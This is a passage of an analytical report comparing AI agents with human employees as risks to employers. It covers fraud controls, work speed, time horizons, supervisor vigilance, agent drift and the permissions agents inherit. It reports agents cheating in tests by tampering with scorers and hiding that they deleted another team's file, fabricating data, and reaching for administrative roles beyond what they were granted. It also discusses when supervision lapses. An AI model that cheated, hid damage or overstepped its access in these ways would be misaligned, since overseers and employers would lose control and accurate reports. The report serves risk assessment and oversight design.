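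The warning signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the examiners looked for them after learning who was guilty, and many honest employees have money troubles. Some tips would also work against an agent. A supplier will complain about a missing payment whether a person or an agent diverted it, and customers and suppliers together provided almost a third of the tips, or roughly one detection in seven. Colleagues can also report an agent's strange invoices if they see them. But an employer can't assume that tips, the most productive source of detection, will work as well against an agent, which has no private life and few people working beside it.

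### Why banks send people on leave

Bank supervisors use employee absences to help expose fraud. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), US banks should keep employees in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance after illegal activity led to several large trading losses, reasoning that most frauds require "the continual presence of the wrongdoer".

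An employee who steals often has to be at work to keep the theft hidden, because the concealment has to be repeated. Suppose a clerk pockets a customer's payment of $1,000. To keep that customer from receiving a reminder, the clerk credits the account with the next customer's payment, then covers the new shortfall with a third customer's money, and so on. Accountants call this lapping. While the clerk is at work, each payment appears in the books only a few days late. When the clerk is away and someone else records the payments correctly, nobody covers the latest shortfall, so the last customer in the chain gets a reminder for a bill they have already paid, and complains.

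Under the current text, which the Federal Reserve revised in October 2025, the leave must therefore last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The bank must cut off the employee's remote access, and colleagues should not carry out instructions from the absent person. Most importantly, another employee must do the daily work, because this exposes unusual activity. Smaller banks may rotate assignments continuously instead.

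The Reserve Bank of India (2025) requires commercial banks to send employees in sensitive positions on leave every year for at least ten working days in a row, without warning them. While away, these employees lose access to every work system except ordinary company email. If someone has not taken the leave, auditors must examine that person's transactions comprehensively. In an earlier circular, *Mandatory leave for employees posted in sensitive positions or areas of operation*, the Reserve Bank said that banks had not been applying their leave policies effectively.

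A fraud in Dixon, Illinois, shows why having someone else do an employee's work during a holiday matters more than the holiday itself. Rita Crundwell, who handled the city's finances, transferred public money to a secret account and spent it on herself. According to the US Justice Department, she collected the city's mail so that nobody else would see the bank statements. When she was away, she asked a relative or other employees to set her mail aside. She had four weeks of paid holiday a year, and in 2011 she took another twelve weeks unpaid.

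Crundwell usually told Kathe Swanson, the clerk who covered for her during that absence, which accounts to request from the bank. This time Swanson was in a hurry and asked for all of them, according to a case study from Auburn University. One was an account she had never heard of, with payments for horses and jewellery, and she took the statements to the mayor. Crundwell's earlier holidays had not exposed her because her colleagues followed her instructions, which the Federal Reserve tells banks to prevent.

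The statistical evidence for mandatory leave is weaker than the reasoning behind it. In ACFE's study, organisations with mandatory leave or job rotation lost a median of $65,000 and detected the fraud after 8 months. Organisations with neither lost $128,000 and took 12 months. But only 27 per cent of the victims had such a policy, and it was four times as common in organisations with at least 100 employees as in smaller ones. Organisations that make people take leave probably do other things well too, so the policy may not explain the whole difference.

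Organisations with employee support programmes lost 36 per cent less to fraud than those without, although the frauds lasted exactly as long. Support might make people less desperate for money, but such a large difference without earlier detection suggests that some of the savings ACFE links to controls are due to the kind of organisation that adopts them. The data also understate the benefit of controls in one way, because if the prospect of compulsory leave stops someone from stealing at all, no examiner reports the case.

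Banks and financial firms detected fraud after a median of 8 months, four months sooner than the overall median. Compulsory leave may not be the reason, because 59 per cent of the perpetrators there were staff-level employees, whose frauds last a median of 8 months across all industries. Cases in which the perpetrator avoided leave are slightly better evidence that compulsory leave helps. Fewer than one perpetrator in ten had refused to take holidays, but the median loss in those cases was $250,000, according to ACFE's page for the study.

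An AI agent takes no holidays or sick days during which someone else might see its work and discover a problem. An employer who wants this check has to suspend the agent's access and give its work to a person or a different system. In some ways this is easier than sending an employee away, since nobody has to warn the agent, and a second system can redo last month's invoices while the first keeps working. Another copy with the same instructions and stored notes would be a poor stand-in, because it may continue the same scheme or repeat the same mistake.

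Scheduling absences is harder for an agent. An agent that works at 42 times a clerk's weekly rate completes a year of the clerk's work in less than nine days. One absence per year's worth of work would fall due about every nine days, but each would still have to last until pending transactions cleared, which the agent's speed doesn't shorten. Two unrelated systems could take turns doing the work. Surprise audits are another option, and they don't require an absence. Organisations that used them detected fraud after 8 months instead of 16, although the same doubts about cause apply. Automated checks on agents can run far more often than absences or surprise audits.

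Mandatory time off also works better against concealment than against mistakes. If an agent has wrongly deleted a file, there is no deception to keep up, so taking the agent off duty won't by itself reveal the loss. A stand-in who needs the file will discover it, but so might anyone else.

### Slow by choice

The $6,300 a month in the worked example may understate how fast an employee could steal, because a careful thief may hold back to avoid notice.

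Eighty-nine per cent of the frauds involved concealment, most often by creating false paper documents (39 per cent) or altering genuine ones (33 per cent). Typing speed evidently did not limit most staff-level thieves, who could have stolen much faster. The accounts clerk who pays 20 invoices an hour could send 500 payments of $100 to a private account in 25 working hours, for a total of $50,000. The median staff-level fraudster took eight months to steal that much.

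ACFE's breakdown by duration does not show that the longest frauds took the least each month, as we would expect if stealing slowly protected the thief. But executives take more each month and also last longer, so stealing slowly may still help when people of the same rank are compared. A skilled forger might also steal quickly for years. It would help to know how fast the 11 per cent who hid nothing were stealing, and how soon someone stopped them.

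For deliberate theft, then, the factor of 42 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Speed could still help a careful agent run more schemes at once. A person can manage false invoices for one invented supplier, but doing it for thirty could be a full-time job. An agent might maintain all thirty, keeping each below the amount that triggers a review, until the total was large enough to notice in the firm's profits. Its advantage would then depend on how many deceptions it could keep consistent, which we can't learn from fraud records.

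Mistakes and overreach differ from fraud because nobody slows down to hide them. Their right baseline is the pace of honest work, which has to be measured in people and AI systems doing ordinary tasks.

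## Laboratory measurements: the pace and endurance of people and AI systems

The worked example assumed an agent that works ten times as fast as an employee and never stops. Laboratory studies allow a rough check of both assumptions, although researchers have seldom timed people and AI systems on the same task. The studies also show how much a supervisor can read and how long they can stay alert, which both affect how soon anyone notices a problem.

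### How fast people work and read

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed how much information people handle in a wide range of activities in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at around 10 bits a second, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so this rate is equivalent to making ten such choices a second.

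For typing, the calculation is:

information rate = characters per second × bits per character

A very fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit of information on average. For example, a reader who has seen "informatio" already knows the next letter. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. This calculation counts only what changes the text, not how hard the typist hits the keys or whether they blink between keystrokes.

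Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, has objected that the estimate of 10 bits ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a far higher figure. The criticism is fair if the estimate is meant to describe the whole nervous system, but it matters less here because those signals don't change anything in a company's records.

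Human slowness protects an employer mainly against harm that needs a new decision at every step, and an AI agent can make those decisions quickly. An employee who forges a hundred different invoices has to make thousands of small choices, while deleting a database takes a single command. An employee can also write a small program and leave it running overnight, and the damage then proceeds at machine speed.

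Supervisors have the same limit. Clicking "approve" conveys a single bit and takes almost no time, but the supervisor has to understand the proposal first. Adults read ordinary prose at about 240 words a minute, so a supervisor who did nothing but read could just keep up with two people typing at full speed.

### How fast AI models work

A language model produces text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranks 87 models by speed as of June 2026, using measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The table converts four of these speeds into words and shows how long a person would need to read the output.

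| Writer | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Time to read one hour's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast human typist | 2.7 | 120 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 Codex | 195 | 8,800 | 37 hours |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 10,000 | 42 hours |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 16,100 | 67 hours |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 48,400 | 202 hours |

A supervisor would need a full working week to read what Gemini 3.5 Flash can write in an hour. But an agent works more slowly than this writing speed suggests, because much of the text is reasoning that the model writes before it acts, and the agent also spends time waiting for other programs to respond.

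The strongest models can be slow. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of nine tests, but took an average of 45 minutes per task and more than four minutes to begin answering. Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of Models* lists GPT-6 Luna on its low setting at 0.6 minutes per task, 75 times as fast. An employer's choice of model and setting can therefore greatly change how fast an agent works.

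A slow model isn't necessarily easier to supervise, because it may be used at hours when nobody is watching. O'Shei considers Fable 5.2 unsuitable for tasks in which a person waits for each answer, and recommends it for jobs such as analysing legal documents overnight.

Employers can also pay for speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30 per cent faster than the previous version, and that customers can make it 2.5 times as fast again for double the price. By Amdahl's law, an agent that spends half its time waiting for other systems would work only about 1.4 times as fast with that 2.5-fold speedup. New models save time in other ways too. OpenAI estimated from simulations that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, compared with 75 for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.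 Astra also scored higher.

### The same task, timed for both

None of these figures includes a human time for comparison. The best source for one is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. It gives no exact figure because the time depends heavily on the company that runs the model and on the agent's set-up. Much of the advantage comes from taking fewer steps. Agents often write a program in one attempt where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have to look up less.

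METR's comparison may overstate how fast the agents are relative to people. The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, and METR thinks an expert doing their usual job would often be quicker. The comparison also leaves out the tasks the agents failed.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on the same computer-based jobs and found that the agents took about 88 per cent less time, which makes them roughly 8.5 times as fast. The agents' work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to cover the gaps.

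The assumed tenfold pace was therefore somewhat high for this kind of work. If "several times" means five, an agent that runs all week diverts money at 21 times the employee's rate instead of 42, and the firm has 11.6 days to stop it before it takes $50,000. At 8.5 times the pace, the agent diverts money at 36 times the employee's rate, and the firm has just under seven days.

### What a time horizon measures

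To calculate the *time horizon* it is best known for, METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes a human expert. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for tasks of each length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and it may need only twenty minutes for them. People easily mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can run.

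In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It has since added longer ones, and its newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of these tasks has been doubling every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement and that a program can't check.

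This changes how often a supervisor has a natural chance to check the work. An employee who spends a 40-hour week on a task goes home four times before finishing it and probably talks to colleagues about it every day. An agent that works five times as fast needs eight hours. If it starts at 6 p.m., it finishes at 2 a.m., and the supervisor sees the work only after it is complete.

The reliability of the one-week figure is disputed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves are less certain. If METR's human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 hours or 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time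 horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation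 Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

These criticisms concern how much useful work an agent can do alone, but damage often requires much less ability. METR counts a thousand unconnected one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The wholesaler's agent likewise repeated a ten-second task until the list was empty. An agent with a one-minute time horizon could have done this, provided somebody let it keep running.

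Agents can run for a long time. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. In January 2026 the software company Cursor described a project in which agents spent close to a week writing a web browser. Cursor used many agents at once, so the project's length is weak evidence of how long any one of them worked. Both companies were describing their own products, and users usually let agents run for much shorter periods.

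### Staying awake and alert

The factor of 4.2 for nonstop work assumes the employee works only the 40 hours a week in their contract. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, and a determined thief or saboteur could use most of them. The agent's advantage in hours over such a person shrinks to a factor of 1.5.

People perform worse after about sixteen hours awake. In 2000 the psychologists Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer tested 39 people, most of them from the transport industry, once during a long period without sleep and once after measured doses of alcohol. After 17 to 19 hours awake, the volunteers did as badly on some tests as they had with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, or worse, and on some tests they responded up to 50 per cent more slowly. After longer periods they were as impaired as at 0.1 per cent. The legal limit for driving in England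 and most of the United States is 0.08 per cent.

Lack of sleep also impairs driving. In *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving*, people who drove on a real road after a sleepless night weaved about as much as drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent. The researchers had to end many of the drives early because the drivers were too tired. In a simulator study, *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, lack of sleep slowed braking and lane changes by 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for alcohol.

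Half a second hardly matters to someone reviewing an agent's work, but other effects of tiredness do. The sleepy drivers in the simulator felt better after coffee even though their driving had become worse, so a tired supervisor may not know when to stop. The review *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* reports that lack of sleep impairs attention most when the task is dull, and that tired people fall back on habit. A supervisor who has approved two hundred harmless requests risks approving the next one out of habit.

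Even rested people find it hard to keep watching for something rare. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British authorities asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a blank clock face with a single hand that moved in small, regular steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Volunteers watched it for two hours without a break and had to respond whenever they saw a double jump. They caught about 85 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and only about three quarters after that. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* calls this the first test of sustained attention.

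Psychologists have repeated the result many times, but they disagree about its cause. Perhaps tired observers see less well. Or they may see just as well but become more reluctant to respond, because double jumps have turned out to be so rare. The share of jumps that people catch cannot separate these explanations, as *Beyond detection rate* points out. Signal detection theory separates them by also counting false alarms. It measures an observer's sensitivity, written *d*′, as:

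*d*′ = *z*(share of real signals caught) − *z*(share of false alarms)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose an observer at first catches 85 per cent of the jumps and mistakenly responds to 5 per cent of the normal steps, which gives a *d*′ of 2.7. Later the observer catches only 75 per cent. If false alarms have fallen to 2 per cent, *d*′ is still 2.7, so the observer sees as well as before but has become more cautious. If false alarms have stayed at 5 per cent, *d*′ has dropped to 2.3.

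Experiments have produced both results. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the subject, describes how John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, sorted the evidence in the 1970s. More than ten studies had found no loss of sensitivity, while others had found one, including five by the same two researchers that all used a clock with a continuously moving hand. The difference matters to employers because the remedies may differ. Breaks and shorter shifts should help supervisors whose sensitivity has fallen. For those who have become too cautious about reporting faults, it may work better to add known faults to the material they check, as airports do by adding images of weapons to luggage scans.

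Fatigue limits the damage an employee can do, but it also delays detection when a supervisor gets tired. If an agent replaces the employee, fatigue no longer limits the damage but still slows the supervisor.

### Whether agents tire

An AI agent needs no sleep, but it may still work less well in its thirtieth hour than in its first. Long runs are more likely to include a mistake even if the agent's performance never declines. If an agent has a chance *p* of doing each step correctly, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p*^*n*. At 99 per cent per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. To show that performance declines during a run, researchers would have to find that the error rate per step rises.

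In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long series of simple steps, along with the plan and knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could fail. Accuracy per step still declined as the series went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were working from already contained their own mistakes. Larger models were also affected by their earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before each answer were not. This is encouraging for current agents, most of which reason this way.

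An agent can also keep working competently while drifting from its instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal, then put them in situations that pushed them towards a different one. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some extent, and the models became more likely to continue patterns in the text as it grew longer.

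Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested much longer runs in *Vending-Bench*, of more than 20 million tokens each. Their agents managed a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. An agent would misread a delivery date or forget an order and then rarely recover. In one run, the agent decided that the daily fee of two dollars was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The failures did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so lack of memory was probably not the cause.

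All three studies tested models that are now at least a year old, and newer models handle much longer tasks. What the studies found could still happen to an agent left alone over a weekend. In the formula for the damage rate, drift raises the share of acts that diverge late in the run, when the agent has been alone longest. A tired employee also makes more mistakes, but usually stops work to rest.

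Agents recover more easily than people do. An operator can end the run and start a new one with an empty record in seconds, while a person needs a night's sleep. But the new run needs some notes about what the old one did, and any mistake in them will carry over.

### How often agents cheat in tests

The damage rate also depends on how often an agent diverges. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete its task, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area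 that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

If each run has the same chance *p* of cheating, the first case comes after 1 ÷ *p* runs on average. The figures in the last column of the table are based on assumed half-hour runs with no breaks between them.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Average number of runs to the first case | Runs until a case is more likely than not | Average time to the first case |
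|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 | 87 | 62.5 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 24 | 17 | 12 hours |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.6 | 1 | 48 minutes |

If GPT-6.2 Astra started at 6 p.m. on a Friday, its first case of cheating would come, on average, at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, just before the wholesaler's supervisor reads the log. The chance of at least one case by 9 a.m. is 64 per cent. An employee who cheated on the same share of tasks, but took two and a half hours per task, would take almost eight weeks to reach the same point.

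The rates are uncertain. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so 0.8 per cent may reflect just a few runs. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, according to Faisal. The first case could therefore come after anywhere from 13 to 83 runs on average.

Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but it built the scenarios to measure cheating, so they probably offer a tempting shortcut more often than most jobs do. Many of the cases of cheating would do an employer little harm, but the rates leave out honest mistakes. Gray Swan did not test people on the same scenarios, so the rates can't be used to compare how often agents and employees cheat.

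An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent. It would cheat on the first day at a firm whose work resembled that one scenario, but might never cheat at another firm. Agents' successes cluster by task in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If cheating follows a similar pattern, a firm would learn more by testing an agent on the firm's own tasks than by comparing published averages.

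Models have improved quickly on this test. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent. But as cheating becomes rarer, the supervisor's job becomes more like watching Mackworth's clock. A supervisor who spends fifteen minutes checking each of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs will go through an average of 124 runs with nothing wrong, over 31 hours, before reaching one with cheating.

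## Usage data and surveys: how long agents run alone and what they may do

An agent's ability to work all weekend increases the damage it can do only if someone leaves it running with access to something valuable. Companies that sell agents can see how long customers let them run unattended, and workers report in surveys what they let agents do. Most of this evidence comes from programming, where agents caught on first.

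### How long agents work between messages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed measurements. Anthropic can follow each session of Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software, from start to finish. The company's researchers timed *turns*, which start when the agent begins work on a user's message and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

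The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The earlier growth was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks some of it came from users' growing trust.

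One turn in a thousand sounds rare, but a firm whose programmers start 5,000 turns a day would have five of them every day.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an outside measurement from spring 2026, found longer runs than Anthropic did. It uses Claude Code records from companies that track their programmers' output with Jellyfish's software. The median run was one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Part of the difference may come from Jellyfish counting time when the agent is idle. In one run of more than three hours, the agent was waiting for automated tests to finish. When Anthropic released a new model, the longest runs briefly exceeded 150 minutes, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range.

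*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's figures for its own agent, Codex, adding up how long each user's agents were active in a day. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, so it reflects how many agents these employees ran at once more than how long each one ran. Users outside OpenAI ran Codex far less. The Next Web points out that all the statistics come from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting the product.

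Some people leave a single agent running overnight. In Anthropic's marketing article *Running auto mode in production*, a customer recalls starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning.

The table applies these run lengths to the wholesaler's agent, which deleted six entries a minute and did serious damage at the 500th.

| Run | Length | Entries deleted |
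|---|---|---|
| Median turn, Anthropic | 45 seconds | 4 |
| 99.9th percentile, September 2025, Anthropic | 25 minutes | 150 |
| 99.9th percentile, January 2026, Anthropic | 45 minutes | 270 |
| 99.9th percentile, spring 2026, Jellyfish Research | 94 minutes | 564 |
| Overnight run, Anthropic's customer | 7 hours | 2,520 |

Users who checked the result of each turn before sending the next message would therefore nearly always see it before the agent had ruined the list. But turn length doesn't show whether anyone was watching. A user may follow every step of a 45-minute turn, or start a 45-second turn and not look at the result until much later.

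The figures also leave out many of the runs that matter most here, those started by a timer or another program with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic's study covers interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also excludes automated runs, although the company calls them "a substantial share of activity". Johnston and colleagues left out runs that were part of a batch script. The public data therefore can't show how long agents typically run when nobody is there to send a message.

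### From approving to watching

At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code's standard settings required the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

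Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who disliked working this way may have quit long before their 750th session.

Few interruptions seem intended to prevent damage. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Some of those corrections may have stopped something harmful, but users can interrupt only while they are present.

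Agents also stop themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 12 per cent of its stops, it was asking for credentials or access it lacked. These requests give the user a chance to refuse, but an agent that already has broad access doesn't need to make them.

Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It used its model Claude to classify each action from its context by what the agent was doing, how risky the action was and whether a person was involved. About 73 per cent of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex.

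A rate of 0.8 per cent is one action in 125. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that each user message triggered around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a chain of ten actions would include at least one about 8 per cent of the time, and a chain of a hundred 55 per cent of the time. In reality, they cluster in certain kinds of work. An agent that edits code may take thousands of actions that anyone can undo, while an agent that answers customers takes an irreversible, though usually harmless, action each time it sends an email.

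The 0.8 per cent figure also excludes damage that builds up over many actions. Anthropic could not link the actions into sessions, so Claude judged each one separately. The wholesaler could have retyped any single entry the agent deleted, so a classifier assessing one deletion at a time might have labelled all 4,000 reversible.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic's manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent. Claude also could not tell real work from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to test for and undo.

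Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it sells agents. It used the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on approval below gives that argument some support, but it doesn't show that occasional watching is enough. The study did not compare how much damage each kind of supervision prevented.

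### What access employers give

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines what agents can access inside the companies that build the most capable ones. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, the non-profit behind the time horizons, assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them.

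In *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings*, Meyers, who heads the US law firm Akerman, writes that the agents worked with permissions and oversight comparable to a human employee's. According to Meyers, METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on permissions or require human review. Agents typically had about the same permissions as the person who started them. One company gave its agents separate login credentials with tailored limits.

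No company could veto the published conclusions, but METR let the companies withdraw at any point without explanation and redact unpublished information. It also held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support. These arrangements would tend to favour the companies, so the finding about permissions is probably not exaggerated. The finding may not apply to other employers, because AI developers have unusual confidence in their own products.

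Meyers also cites a METR survey in which roughly 40 per cent of people who work with advanced agents gave them unrestricted command execution "for low-stakes work", meaning the agents could run any command on the computer without asking. Later in the article, Meyers repeats the figure without the qualification, which makes it sound as if 40 per cent of users trust agents with anything. Giving an agent unrestricted access to a spare laptop is much less risky than giving it the same access to a company's main servers.

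The figure probably comes from a survey of 349 technical workers that METR ran between February and April 2026. METR recruited participants through the programming site GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. Academics and doctoral students made up 37 per cent of the sample, and half of all participants regularly used Claude Code. The survey asked about permissions and review, but METR's main analysis deals with productivity. The 40 per cent figure therefore suggests that the practice is common among keen users, but it is weaker evidence of how common it is in ordinary firms.

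A larger survey found more caution. In late April 2026 the programmers' website Stack Overflow asked 1,100 developers and other professionals about agents. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 63 per cent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60 per cent block them from making unapproved system changes. SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) words the first result differently, as rarely or never letting agents complete tasks "without human intervention".

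The two surveys can both be right. A programmer may let an agent run any command on a test machine but still check the result before using it. That would count as unrestricted execution in METR's survey and as human intervention in Stack Overflow's. Stack Overflow's respondents also used agents less, with only 59 per cent using them at work, so some of the 63 per cent may have had no agent to leave alone. Even in Stack Overflow's survey, more than a third let agents run unattended at least sometimes.

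Usage records suggest that people are less cautious than they say they are in surveys. Users started 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips all permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

METR's finding suggests that a comparison between one agent and one employee should start from equal authority. In the fraud example, that means using the staff-level rows and leaving out the executive's access. But the same permissions may still matter more when an agent holds them, because people leave most of their access unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which the accounts it examined used only 1 per cent of their permissions. An agent looking for a way to finish a task may discover within minutes that the accounts password also opens the payroll system,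 which a clerk might never notice.

### How agents end up with more access than they need

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) explains how agents inherit programmers' permissions. A programmer's computer typically holds a key for logging in to servers, a token (a kind of password for programs) for changing code on GitHub, a profile for renting cloud computers and perhaps another token for publishing software. An agent running on that computer can use all of them, even if its task is to correct a spelling mistake.

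Programmers have for years held the same keys that agents now borrow, usually without harm. An agent works faster and also starts other programs whose behaviour its own safeguards do not monitor. *Agent Authenticator* proposes replacing borrowed keys with limited permissions that a named person signs for, so that every use can be traced to someone accountable.

A token may also be named for the job it was created for but allow much more, as in the case of the firm PocketOS in the next section. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found that 99.8 per cent had more privileges than they needed.

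Users create the same problem when they write their own rules. Claude Code lets them list commands that the agent may run without asking. Anthropic reports that almost half of the active users of the command-line version had done so by June 2026. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed any command that starts the programming language Python or something similar. The second rule permits nearly as much as the first, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files, sends data elsewhere or starts other programs.

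An agent may also choose broader access than it needs. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check stopped it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that agents often pick a tool with high privileges when one with fewer privileges would do. A hurried employee might try the same shortcut, but in many firms would have to request the role from an administrator, who might ask why.

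Consumer agents also gain authority one account at a time. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through the accounts the user connects. Each connection has an obvious use, but together they let one agent read a hotel's offer, pay for the room and email the user's employer about the dates. A human assistant might have the same access, but would probably handle only a few bookings a day and tell the user if one looked strange.

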